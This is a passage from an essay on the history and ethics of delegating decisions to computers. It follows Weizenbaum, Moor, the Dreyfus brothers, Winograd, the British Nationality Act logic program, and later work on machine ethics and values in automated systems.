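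John Penrose, for the government, said the issue was whether a court should consider launch on warning at all, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the Supreme Court's 1857 ruling in favour of slavery. He argued that the constitution left military and diplomatic affairs to Congress and the president, and that Congress had approved any such capability by paying for it. One judge objected that appropriating money is not approval. Penrose also defended the capability itself. He said a missile from a submarine off Washington might arrive in three minutes, or 90 seconds in another year, and an enemy should have to consider that the United States could still respond.

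Neither court decided whether a president may delegate such a decision to a machine. The lower court dismissed the case as a political question. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985) reported that the appeal court upheld the dismissal in November 1985 on different grounds. There was no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, and federal courts do not give advisory opinions. The procedure Johnson had sued over was secret, so Johnson could not show the court what it was.

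Successive presidents kept the option of a prompt launch, according to the National Security Archive. In November 2024 Biden, by then president, agreed with Xi Jinping of China that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons in general. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that governments meeting in Geneva that November had agreed to start drafting rules but had not decided whether the rules would be binding.

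## The view that some decisions should stay with people

Most critics of automatic missile defence objected that it might fail. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that people should not hand certain decisions to a computer even if it would get them right. Two members of the IJCAI-85 panel on the limits of expert systems, Stuart Dreyfus and Terry Winograd, reached a similar conclusion from arguments about what rule-based programs could do.

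### Weizenbaum's moral claim

Weizenbaum came to his view partly because of ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a person's typed sentences into questions and prompts. If someone mentioned her mother, the program might print a request to hear more about her family, though it held no information about mothers or families beyond a list of keywords. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it, yet she asked him to leave the room so she could type to it in private. In 1966, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues suggested that such a system could handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled that a psychiatrist could think so little of what happens between a therapist and a patient.

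Weizenbaum felt the same about judges. John McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum called the question "a monstrous obscenity". Moor (1979) quotes his explanation in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* Weizenbaum conceded that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some might even be correct. But he thought a computer would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

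He argued that the bases for a computer's decisions would be unacceptable because they would be alien to human concerns. People learn much of what they know by having a human body, depending on others as children, and being treated as human by other people. They cannot put all of this knowledge into words, so they cannot type it all into a machine. A computer that learned from its own experience would be learning from a different kind of experience. On this view, a judge who sends a burglar to prison for a year understands the punishment because he too could lose a year of his life. A program could store reoffending statistics and the sentences in similar cases, but it would lack that understanding.

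Bruce Buchanan of Stanford, who had worked on both DENDRAL and MYCIN, saw that this was a moral claim. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, described the book as being about the immorality of using computers for tasks that only humans ought to do. He thought that even readers who learned nothing new about computers could benefit from its challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. On this reading, a program's accuracy could neither prove nor refute Weizenbaum's claim, whether the program made terrible mistakes or sentenced more consistently than every judge in the country.

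Weizenbaum was less convincing on which projects scientists should refuse. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, quotes his two criteria. The first rules out work that ought to disgust every civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. The second rules out work with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, such as automatic speech recognition. In the book, Weizenbaum put the animal experiment in the same category as replacing people in roles that involve respect, understanding and love. Downes agrees that moral limits on science are a proper subject for debate but finds these criteria weak. He is right that they are weak, because people differ in what disgusts them and almost every important invention has had side effects that nobody foresaw. The argument from alien grounds at least gives a reason that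 someone could examine.

Weizenbaum also had to address the fact that some people wanted the machine. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of expert systems research, and the writer Pamela McCorduck cited English studies in which many patients were more comfortable and candid with a computer terminal than with a doctor. Reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, Weizenbaum accepted that many patients preferred computers. He asked what was wrong with doctors, or with their working conditions, that made patients prefer a computer, and he wanted people to fix that first. He feared a "Faustian bargain" in which people would give up the right and responsibility to determine their own values in exchange for conveniences. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks the patients' preference settles the question, but it offers little to a patient who needs treatment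 now and has no good doctor.

### Moor's reply

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. Weizenbaum had argued that computers, like strangers to a culture, must decide on grounds inappropriate to the context. Moor answered that an informed outsider can decide competently. A visiting physician may treat disease better than anybody in an isolated tribe, and a computer that never has a bacterial infection may still be very good at deciding how to treat one.

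Moor also complained that Weizenbaum had not explained what he meant by "bases". If Weizenbaum meant the computer's internal operation, Moor found it hard to see why that should matter as long as the computer reliably made good decisions. Any program that surpassed people would probably work differently from them. If Weizenbaum meant the justifications the computer could offer, nobody could know in advance that these would always be unacceptable. A program might one day support a ruling with detailed precedents or even a superb philosophical theory of justice. Moor thought this might never happen but saw no contradiction in supposing it could.

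The example of the physician is about performance, and Weizenbaum had already granted that a computer might decide correctly. Moor accepted that there may be good reasons to deny outsiders the power to make some decisions, however able they are. A foreign judge might know English law perfectly and still have no right to sit in an English court. To that extent, the reply does not refute the moral claim.

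Moor's question about "bases" is harder for Weizenbaum to answer. A coin toss can produce a correct verdict, but nearly everyone would agree that a court should not use one, because a defendant deserves to have someone consider the reasons. A program that considered the evidence and cited the right precedents would not reach its verdict by chance, so Weizenbaum has to say what the defendant would still be missing. His best answer is a decision, made by someone who understands punishment, that the defendant deserves it. Trial by jury rests partly on a similar idea, since few people defend juries only by claiming that they are more accurate than judges.

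That answer is somewhat persuasive for sentencing and psychotherapy, where being understood by another person may be part of what someone is owed, but hardly persuasive for choosing an antibiotic, where the patient mainly wants the right drug. Weizenbaum therefore had a serious case for keeping some decisions with people, but he did not show that it held "always and necessarily" or clearly explain how to tell such decisions from ordinary technical ones.

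Weizenbaum and Moor also disagreed about what kind of argument could settle whether some decisions should stay with people. Weizenbaum used the phrase "the imperialism of instrumental reason" for the habit of considering only which means best achieve an end. In one of his examples, given in University of St Andrews lecture notes on *Computer Power and Human Reason*, scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam did not feel able to oppose it on moral grounds alone, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. Moor recommended an instrumental view of computer decisions, comparing their consequences with those of human decisions. Weizenbaum would have thought that this comparison assumed the answer, because it treats a judge as a means of producing verdicts.

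### Dreyfus's five stages

At IJCAI-85, Stuart Dreyfus made the testable claim that human skill develops through five stages and that a system built from rules can reach only the third. He and his brother Hubert, a philosopher and long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, had studied how people learn to fly aircraft, play chess, drive and speak a second language. They published the full account in *Mind over Machine* (1986), where driving was one of their main examples.

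| Stage | How the person decides | A driver at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies fixed rules to features that a beginner can recognise | Changes gear when the speedometer reaches a set number |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses features that are learned from examples and hard to define | Listens to the engine as well |
| Competent | Chooses a goal and a plan, and concentrates on what matters for them | Picks the quickest route and ignores the scenery |
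| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Senses on a wet bend that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Sees what matters and usually does the right thing without working it out | Slows down without thinking about it |

A program can follow the novice's rules, and its builders can add more features and a procedure for choosing between plans. According to Dreyfus, this can make the program competent but not proficient. A proficient driver senses that she is going too fast because the bend resembles others where she had to slow down, not because she has worked it out from the angle of the bend, the rain and her speed. Dreyfus thought that an expert has a store of such experiences far larger than her vocabulary for describing them, so no list of features and rules could replace it.

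This would also explain why builders found it so hard to get rules out of specialists. An expert asked for her rules goes back to the ones she learned as a beginner, which she no longer uses. The Dreyfuses emphasized Feigenbaum's complaint that experts would agree with a rule and then add that anyone who had seen enough patients, or enough rocks, would know it wasn't really true. Feigenbaum took this to mean that the experts had further rules they had not yet put into words, but the Dreyfuses thought there were none to find.

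They supported their view with an experiment on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan had to add numbers he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own, although the arithmetic should have left him almost no attention for working out moves. The result is striking, though it concerns only one player. It suggests that a master can play well without conscious calculation, but it doesn't show that his brain follows no rules.

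Moor had made much the same point against Hubert Dreyfus's earlier work. Behaviour that looks lawless at one level may be regular at another, and a computer might be able to carry out the processes beneath skilled behaviour even though the expert is unaware of them. This counts against the claim that no machine could ever be an expert, but not against Stuart Dreyfus's claim about expert systems. Their builders relied on rules that specialists could state, and an interview cannot uncover processes that the specialist is unaware of.

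Another weakness of his ranking is its assumption that a program restricted to the competent person's methods will achieve only the competent person's results. A computer can apply simple methods much faster than people can, and without getting tired. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining around 200 million positions a second, without needing Kaplan's kind of intuition. Some later chess programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves, without anyone writing the judgement down as rules. This fits Dreyfus's view of rules rather well, but it shows that his limit did not apply to machines in general.

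The brothers allowed some exceptions. They accepted that XCON was a success, because so many combinations of components are possible that even experienced technical editors had to work through an order step by step. Nobody had an intuitive grasp of the task that the program would have had to match. They also did not object to a merely competent system where competence was good enough, or where a person used it as an aid. They worried that junior staff who learned from such a system would think of expertise as a large stock of rules and never get past the third stage themselves. An organisation that let the program decide everything might eventually have nobody able to recognise its mistakes.

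### Winograd's argument about blindness

Winograd began by observing that the builder of an expert system must choose which objects, properties and relations the program will represent before writing the rules that connect them. A program for configuring computers needs cabinets, boards and slots, for example, and a medical program needs organisms, symptoms and drugs. Anything the builder leaves out can't affect the result, however good the rules are. Winograd called this blindness, and he developed the idea with Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister, in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986).

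Like programs, people have blind spots, because any way of describing a situation leaves things out. Winograd thought that when a description stops working, a person can realize that the trouble is how she has been looking at the problem and describe it in new terms, while a program keeps using the terms its builders gave it.

The plant manager's 1980 dispute over XCON is a good example, although the example is not Winograd's. Better rules for choosing missing parts would not have helped, because the mistake was to treat every incomplete order as a machine to be completed, when some customers might have wanted spares.

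XCON improved each time because a person outside the program noticed the problem and had the power to interrupt the program. A defender of expert systems could argue that blindness is therefore curable, since builders can always add a feature they overlooked. But an autonomous system would have kept shipping the parts until someone complained. That would have been a nuisance with computer orders, but a program treating patients or interpreting missile warnings might have done its damage by then.

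Winograd's contrast is too flattering to people, who often fail to step back. A clerk who works from a form may be just as unable to handle a case that doesn't fit it. Winograd knew this, and in a later essay he compared artificial intelligence to bureaucracy, which also gains efficiency by fixing its categories in advance. But a clerk can sometimes see that a case is odd and take it to a supervisor. People would lose much of this advantage if a program could reliably detect unfamiliar cases and pass them on. Most expert systems of 1985 could not do this, as MYCIN's treatment of cholera had shown.

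Like Dreyfus, Winograd saw uses for such programs, which he thought could work well in subjects where people already agreed on the terms and the relevant features rarely changed. He objected to calling them experts because the word encouraged people to expect them to cope outside those limits. His argument therefore supports keeping a person in charge where surprises are common or mistakes cannot be undone, but gives little reason to do so elsewhere.

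### A citizenship law as a program

Law was a promising subject for avoiding both objections. Where a statute already set out the rules and the relevant features, builders did not have to extract a lawyer's intuitions or choose the features themselves. Kowalski and Sergot brought the subject to IJCAI-85 in *Computer Representation of the Law* (1985). They belonged to a group at Imperial College, London, that had already turned much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into a program. The group chose that Act because it was new, largely self-contained and not yet complicated by court decisions.

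The main account is *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986). Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into about 500 rules in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. The group used Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer writes statements of the form "A if B and C" and the computer looks for a way to prove A. By December 1983, a part with about 150 rules was running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

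The first clause of the Act deals with children born in the United Kingdom. In slightly simplified wording, the group's rule for it was:

- Person *x* becomes a British citizen on date *y*, under section 1(1), if
- *x*'s place of birth is the United Kingdom,
- *x*'s date of birth is *y*,
- *y* is no earlier than 1 January 1983, when the Act took effect, and
- on date *y* at least one parent of *x* is a British citizen or is settled in the United Kingdom.

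Other rules defined "parent" and set out the ways of losing citizenship. The program worked backwards from a question, as MYCIN did. In one example, the question was whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program displayed questions about where and when he was born and who his father was. It then needed the status of his father, William, and the user confirmed that William had been a citizen of the United Kingdom and Colonies, with the right to live in Britain, the day before the Act took effect. The program concluded that Peter was a citizen under section 1(1), and the user could trace the conclusion back through each rule.

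Cases like Peter's need no great legal skill, and a program can settle them once somebody has supplied the facts. Getting the rules right was harder. The group first treated being someone's parent as a permanent relation. Later they reached a section that counted a man as the father of only his legitimate children, and another that allowed a child to become legitimate when the parents married. Under the Act, a man could therefore become a child's father years after the birth, so the group had to add a date to the relation and change every rule that mentioned parents. Sergot and colleagues admitted that the ease of such a change depended largely on luck in the original choice of terms. Even though the rules were already written down, people had to recognise that the program's description of a family was wrong and replace it.

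Newborn babies found abandoned in Britain caused a different problem. The Act treats such a baby as having been born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats a statement as false if it cannot prove it. A straightforward translation would therefore have denied the baby citizenship because it could not prove that either unknown parent qualified, which is the opposite of what Parliament intended. The group avoided this by having the user answer some of the questions. They also noticed that the Act had no provision for cases where the parents later turned up and neither qualified. On the group's reading, the earlier conclusion would have to be withdrawn. Somebody with authority would have to decide whether a child should lose citizenship in that way.

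### Where the Act calls for judgement

Some parts of the Act depend on vague conditions, such as whether a person is of good character, has a reasonable excuse or knows enough English. The group did not try to define these. The program assumed that such a condition was met and gave a qualified answer, for example that Peter was a citizen if he was of good character, which an official still had to decide. The group thought that rules of thumb from past cases might eventually reduce some vague terms to concrete ones, but deliberately left such rules out.

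Other parts give a choice to the Secretary of State, the government minister responsible. Parents who want to register certain children born abroad normally have twelve months from the birth to apply, but the minister may extend this to six years in special circumstances. The group wrote one rule for the normal period and another for the longer one, which applied only if the minister had decided to allow the extension. The program could work out what followed from the minister's decision, but it contained nothing about how to make that decision. The group left out several other provisions that involved the minister's discretion.

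This division of labour would have suited Weizenbaum fairly well, because the program applied rules and a person made the judgement. But the program's answer about Peter is safe only as long as somebody takes the words "if he is of good character" seriously. An office under pressure to clear its backlog could start treating them as a formality, and the program's assumption that he met the condition would then become the decision.

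### Leith's objection and the answer to it

Philip Leith of Queen's University Belfast attacked the project in *The Computer Journal* in 1986, accusing the Imperial College team of having "a muddled view of the legal process". He had trained in computer science before moving to a law school. In his view, lawyers argue about what a statute's words mean, judges change the meaning as they apply it, and the facts are in dispute, so a statute does not contain a settled core of rules that can be copied into a machine.

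Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, repeated the argument and supported it with interviews he and John Morison had conducted with barristers. One who specialised in licensing said that court decisions had defined every word of the statute. Another thought that success in almost every case depended on the judge. Leith imagined two lawyers waving printouts at a judge, each with an expert system's result in their own favour. He argued that a program uses a fixed interpretation of the law, which the people in court are trying to change.

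He also criticised the program's logic, but less convincingly. He thought the team had misunderstood the words "if" and "then", and he described their ordinary if-then rules as counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened if the facts had been different. The Act does contain some counterfactuals, such as one about a man who would have become a citizen if he had not died, but Sergot and colleagues treated these separately and acknowledged that they were difficult.

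The barristers' evidence is better, though it comes from people who work largely on disputes. Most questions about citizenship, such as whether a child born in Leeds to two British citizens is British, never reach a barrister. Leith was therefore wrong if he meant that no part of the law is settled enough for a program to apply. But he was right that the Nationality Act was an unusually favourable test, because the team had picked a statute with no case law, and its terms would become more complicated as soon as courts began to interpret them.

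The team had partly answered him in advance. In their 1986 article, they wrote that they had not tackled the "much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning". They had aimed only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases and had never meant to produce a fully working system. Home Office officials who had helped to draft the Act saw a demonstration in January 1984 and pointed out that such a program might also help people draft legislation, by showing what a proposed rule would imply before it became law. The case of the abandoned baby suggests that this was a good idea.

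Leith had some reason to think that the ambition was greater. He quoted Robert Kowalski, who led the group, as saying in 1980 that first-order predicate logic, the formal system Prolog draws on, was the only language suitable for representing information. He also quoted Marek Sergot's 1982 statement that a law written in logic could serve as a program "which interprets the law". The 1986 article made a more cautious claim than either remark, and the Nationality Act program supports only that claim.

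In *Critical note—artificial intelligence and legal reasoning*, Richard Susskind, a lawyer who built legal expert systems, described what that version leaves out. He wrote that solving a legal problem involves assembling the facts, breaking the legal sources into usable units, and fitting the facts under the general terms of those units, all before drawing any conclusion. Sadri had broken the Act into units when she translated it, and the program drew the conclusions, but the user did most of the rest by answering the questions. A user who typed "yes" to the question of whether a parent was settled in Britain might have decided the whole case.

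Kowalski and Sergot later moved some way towards Leith's position. In *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990), they suggested that systems with a single, fixed interpretation of a statute could assist with the routine administration of complicated laws. For advising citizens or testing proposed legislation, they preferred systems that could hold several interpretations, including conflicting ones. Even in routine administration, an official who let a single-interpretation program decide claims would be enforcing one reading of the statute, and a claimant who read it differently would need a person with the authority to hear the argument.

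## The view that tested competence should decide

James Moor replied to Weizenbaum as part of a broader argument about when computers should have authority. Moor proposed that people should judge a computer's decisions as they judge anyone else's, by evidence of how good those decisions are, and should let computers decide wherever that would do more good. He was writing in 1979, when MYCIN was a laboratory prototype and work on XCON had only just begun, so he was mostly asking what people should do if competent programs arrived.

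### What counts as a decision

One objection was that computers do not make decisions at all, and that a computer is only an elaborate version of a coin that people toss to decide something. Moor answered by separating a narrow sense of "making a decision" from a broad one. In the narrow sense, it means just selecting something, as when an audience member picks a card for a magician, and people can use a coin to do this. The broad sense also includes first finding out what the options are and weighing them.

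His counterexample was a program for playing checkers that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. It could not search every line of play to the end, because Samuel estimated that a game involved about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per nanosecond. The program looked a few moves ahead instead and gave each resulting position a score of the form

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + ...

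Each f measured a feature of the board, such as one side's advantage in pieces, and each w was the weight given to that feature. The program played many games, some against itself, and in doing so adjusted the weights and replaced unhelpful features with others from a stockpile. It surveyed its options, evaluated them and chose one, which Moor considered a perfect example of deciding in the broad sense. He did not think it mattered that the program was unconscious, since drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else.

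Another objection was that people who use computers to make decisions are still the ones deciding. Moor thought this confused the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many Americans may have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which the constitution grants through an election. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Likewise, if a hospital gave a program the final say over doses, the hospital would be using the program, but the program would be deciding. Thompson's "empowerment" is a grant of power in this sense.

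This is partly a dispute about words, since saying that the program "selects" the dose rather than "decides" it changes nothing for the patient. But Moor had a practical reason for insisting on "decides". Delegating decisions means delegating control, and people who think of a program as a calculator may not notice that they have done so.

### Evidence of competence

Moor called his position empiricist. He held that how well a computer can do a given task is a matter of fact that people can gather evidence about, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people. He therefore disagreed with both enthusiasts and critics of artificial intelligence. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, had predicted in 1958 that machines would cover the whole range of human problems "in the visible future", and Moor saw no strong evidence for this. Hubert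 Dreyfus had concluded that further significant progress was extremely unlikely, partly because early projects had failed. Moor replied that the same argument could be made against any science in its early stages.

Moor also did not think that mathematics settled the matter. Alan Turing had proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will stop or run for ever. Moor pointed out that this limit seems to apply to people too, and that computers would probably be better than people at judging complicated cases.

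DENDRAL showed why he wanted evidence about particular tasks. It was as good as the best chemists at working out the structure of certain families of molecules from mass spectrometry readings, but no better than a novice in most of chemistry. A laboratory that trusted it with chemistry in general would have made a serious mistake, despite the excellent evidence for its skill with those molecules.

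The kind of evidence needed to show competence depends on the decision. Moor described some decisions as having clear standards, meaning that anyone can classify the result as correct or incorrect. When a gambler bets on horses, for example, his record of wins and losses matters far more than whether he can explain his picks. Other decisions have fuzzy standards. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades were "correct", but a colleague can ask why an essay got a B and judge the answer. Moor gave more weight to the reasons and less to the record when the standards were fuzzier.

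Checkers has clear standards for judging competence, and Samuel's program had beaten a champion, Robert Nealey. Moor still wanted a substantial record against a variety of opponents. He was right to be cautious, because Nealey won a rematch in 1963, and in 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against two contenders for the world title.

Moor's example of fuzzy standards was MYCIN, because specialists often disagree about the best treatment for an infection. In a preliminary test, experts had found 75 percent of its recommendations acceptable. Moor thought that a doctor who didn't know the program's overall record could still check its competence in a particular case by asking for its reasoning. This was too optimistic, because MYCIN could display a rule but not the reason for it, as with its tetracycline rule. Doctors who did not already know the reason could not tell whether the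 rule was sound, so the explanations were most useful to specialists, who needed the advice least.

The category of fuzzy standards also covers both questions that have a right answer and questions that may not. There is usually a fact about which drug would have worked best against an infection, even if specialists never agree on it, but there may be no such fact about which career to choose, another of Moor's examples. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who distinguishes choices like that from questions such as which stock will bring the best return. Chang believes that in a hard choice neither option may be better, without the two being equal, and that a person settles the matter by committing to one. Even if a computer gave superb reasons for becoming a lawyer, that would not show it had found the right answer.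 Moor's method therefore suits medicine better than decisions about how to live, with judicial sentencing somewhere in between.

Moor thought that a good enough performance could in principle justify trusting a computer without looking inside it, just as people trust one another's judgement on the basis of performance without inspecting brains. In practice he recommended examining the program as well, because one that performs well in general may still have hidden bugs. Parnas's point that a program's behaviour can change abruptly is a stronger reason for examining it, since it makes the same good record a less reliable guide to a program's next decision than to a doctor's.

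Moor wanted people to ask exactly what a computer was competent to do and how that competence had been demonstrated. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20 percent layoff, when it had only listed the 20 percent of employees with the least seniority. The managers had made the decision and were using the computer to avoid responsibility for it. He worried more about missile launches, where the people using the computer might themselves overestimate its competence.

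### The three maxims

People might have reason to forbid a program certain decisions even if it is competent to make them. Moor considered three general rules that would forbid such decisions, called them "dubious maxims" and gave a counterexample to each.

Moor rejected the maxim that computers should never make decisions that humans want to make. He saw its appeal, since people enjoy running their own lives. A computer could competently decide which shoe someone should put on first in the morning, but the intrusion would make that person's life worse. But he thought that if a computer could make certain medical decisions far better than doctors, and this would save many lives, the computer should make them even if the doctors wanted to go on doing so.

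He also rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions that humans can make more competently. Some factory work is so boring, and some long space journeys would be so dangerous, that it might be better to accept slightly worse decisions from a machine to spare people the experience. These examples work because the machine benefits the people who would otherwise do the job. It would be harder to defend a machine that spared doctors a tedious task but gave their patients slightly worse treatment.

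Moor argued against the maxim he considered most plausible, that computers should never make decisions that humans cannot override. He imagined a country where human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year. After computers take over the driving, people still get where they want to go and deaths fall substantially, but the accident rate soars whenever passengers override the computer. Moor concluded that there would be a persuasive case for not letting passengers override it.

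This argument succeeds against a universal rule. If the facts were as he described them, leaving the override in place would kill people. But he stipulated those facts, and they would be difficult to establish. An accident rate for all overrides would combine foolish ones with those in which a passenger had seen something the computer missed. Engineers might be able to prevent only the foolish ones, or limit passengers to stopping the car. The average could also hide a rare fault that affected every car at once, when a passenger's ability to stop the car would matter much more.

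Airbus made a similar but more limited choice with its A320 airliner, which entered service in 1988. The pilots fly the aircraft, but in normal operation its flight computers stop them from banking too steeply or raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift, however hard they pull on the controls.

Moor's example is easier to accept if only the passengers lose the power to override the computer, and a government could still order the cars off the road if the accident figures got worse. Moor did not draw this distinction, but his position seems to require it. He insisted that people must keep asking whether a computer is competent, and there would be little point in asking if nobody could withdraw an incompetent one.

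### Holding experts to the same test

Randall Davis made a related argument on the IJCAI-85 panel with Stuart Dreyfus and Winograd. He wanted people who asked about the limits of expert systems to ask the same questions about human experts. He also accepted that rule-based systems would continue to fail sometimes, and thought builders should design for this instead of waiting for a version that never failed.

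His comparison partly weakens the other panelists' objections. Doctors also have blind spots, misjudge unfamiliar cases and fail to explain how they reached a diagnosis, yet hospitals let them practise. A critic who rejects a program because it makes mistakes needs to know how many mistakes the doctor makes. But the comparison favours doctors in two respects. Every copy of a program makes the same mistakes, while doctors in different hospitals tend to make different ones. In 1985 hospitals also knew much more about how doctors go wrong, such as when they are tired or have just seen a similar case, than about how programs do.

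Davis's advice about failure suited XCON, because the assembly technicians would usually catch its mistakes. A missile defence had no later stage at which someone could catch them. The advice also complicates Moor's car example, since a car whose passengers cannot intervene needs another way to fail safely, such as stopping at the side of the road.

The human expert was not obviously the right standard. John Fox, who presented *Judgement, Policy, and the Harmony Machine* (1985) at the same conference, observed in a 1990 editorial that builders of expert systems had largely taken their inspiration from what human experts do. Other researchers wanted to make more use of classical decision theory, which concerns how people ought to decide when they are uncertain. If specialists habitually overprescribe a drug, a panel of specialists will give full marks to a program that imitates them perfectly,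 but the program will do badly when judged by decision theory.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck had far higher hopes. In their book *The Fifth Generation*, they described Japan's national project to build computers for artificial intelligence and urged the United States to respond. They expected machines to reason with vast amounts of knowledge for any purpose people proposed, including medical diagnosis and management decisions. They also looked forward to a "geriatric robot" that would bathe and feed old people, take them out into the sun and, best of all in their view, listen to the same stories again and again without getting bored.

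Moor would have considered most of these claims forecasts and asked for evidence of past performance. Feigenbaum had good evidence that programs like DENDRAL could equal specialists at narrow tasks, but none that the same methods would produce a good companion. The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s without delivering the general reasoning machines that its supporters had expected.

McCorduck had given a better argument in *Machines Who Think*, her 1979 history of the field. Replying to Weizenbaum on judges, she wrote that she would rather take her chances with an impartial computer, because human judges had often treated women and minorities badly. The competence view is most attractive in cases like this, since a defendant facing a prejudiced judge gains little from being understood by another human being. But McCorduck assumed that the computer would be impartial, which would have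 to be tested.

### The one thing Moor would forbid

Moor thought the one kind of decision computers should never make was what people's basic goals and values ought to be, and which should take priority. These values included promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering, and seeking truth. People use them to judge everything else, including computers, and by definition have no further values by which to judge them. Since people want computers to serve human ends, they have an obvious reason not to let a computer replace those ends, for instance by putting its own welfare above that of humans.

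He thought the prohibition would rarely be an obstacle, because people seldom decide to change their basic values. He held that computers might one day be justified in making many other kinds of decisions, including the major ones about how society operates.

Moor also held that people remain responsible for the decisions they give to computers. A computer that is not a person, he argued, can cause an outcome without being morally or legally responsible for it. "One cannot sue a computer," he wrote. People therefore had a continuing duty to check that a computer was competent and that using it served their values better than leaving the decision to a person. He feared that economic pressure would discourage them from checking.

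An IBM presentation from the same year reached the opposite conclusion from the same premise. One of its slides, reproduced in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), states that a computer can never be held accountable and "must never make a management decision". Moor's conclusion is more reasonable. A company can hold a manager accountable for choosing a program, testing it and continuing to use it, even if the program makes thousands of decisions that the manager never sees. But this works only if the company does so, and the slide's rule is harder to evade.

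Moor's position still had support in 2017, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from technology, adopted the principle that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI, and should set the objectives. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, illustrated the principle by asking whether passengers would let a self-driving car choose their destination. The car might recognise that they wanted to eat, but they usually have a particular restaurant in mind. Moor's prohibition would not cover this case, because choosing a restaurant does not change anyone's basic values. He would have had to object to it on the same grounds as he objected to a computer choosing which shoe to put on first.

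### Values that nobody chose

A ban on computers choosing values is useful only if people can tell when a computer is choosing them. Mitchell Waldrop, the reporter who had warned researchers in Austin about the public's fears, gave a reason to doubt that people can. He argued in the spring of 1987 that intelligent machines will embody values "whether their programmers consciously intend them to or not".

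Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that a program has to decide whether to give a patient an antibiotic, and that the probability of infection is p. Let B be the benefit of the drug to a patient who has the infection, and C the harm it does to one who does not. Giving the drug does more good than harm on average if pB is greater than (1 - p)C, which is the same as saying that

p > C / (B + C).

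If the benefit of treating an infection is nine times the harm of a needless prescription, the program should treat anyone whose probability of infection is above 0.1. A programmer who sets the threshold at 0.5 makes the program count a missed infection and a needless prescription as equally bad, though he may have thought 0.5 was neutral and never considered the question. MYCIN's certainty factors were not probabilities, but a cut-off for acting on them would also have implied a view of which mistakes were worse.

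*A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987) begins with Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer who grew tired of stories about robots that destroy their makers. He imagined engineers building three laws into every robot. It must not injure people or let them come to harm, it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with the first two. Waldrop wanted "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the same spirit. According to the encyclopedia article *Machine ethics*, this was apparently the first use of the term.

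Waldrop saw a possible starting point in the work of Jaime Carbonell, who had written a program that interpreted political events from either a conservative or a liberal point of view, depending on its hierarchy of goals. Waldrop thought builders might write a hierarchy of ethical goals in a similar way, though he admitted that the hard part would be saying exactly what the goals were. Asimov's laws have the same difficulty, since a robot surgeon could not operate without some account of when a cut counts as an injury.

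Up to this point Waldrop's argument supports Moor's, because if programs will carry values anyway, people should choose those values deliberately. In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, Moor (2006) later supported developing machines that reason explicitly about ethics, but warned that people had no agreed ethical theory to give them and that the machines lacked the common sense to recognise harm. Such a machine could apply human values without having any authority to replace them.

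Deborah Johnson of the University of Virginia, an early writer on computer ethics, went further in the journal *Minds and Machines*. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Johnson (2025) argued that people cannot obey the prohibition on letting computers choose human values and goals, because of the nature of values and how closely computer decisions involve them.

Her earlier work helps explain why. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, reject Waldrop's wording because they do not think values can be inside a program. Values are what people consider important, and code consists of symbols that mean something only to people. A decision that favours some people over others comes from the code together with the organisations and customs around it.

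Their main example is a study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering, which was designed to be gender-neutral. Whenever someone opened a page on the social network, the system auctioned the advertising space based on each advertiser's bid and how likely the person was to click. Companies selling consumer goods bid high for young women, so showing the job advertisement to women cost more, and fewer women than men saw it. Someone checking the code for a preference for men would have found only instructions for running an auction and keeping costs down.

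This is also a problem for McCorduck's impartial computer. The program in the example was impartial in that nobody had given it a preference, yet women still saw fewer of the job advertisements. McCorduck could reply that researchers could measure the result and the company could change it, which is often harder with a prejudiced judge. That is a good reply, but it depends on someone checking the results.

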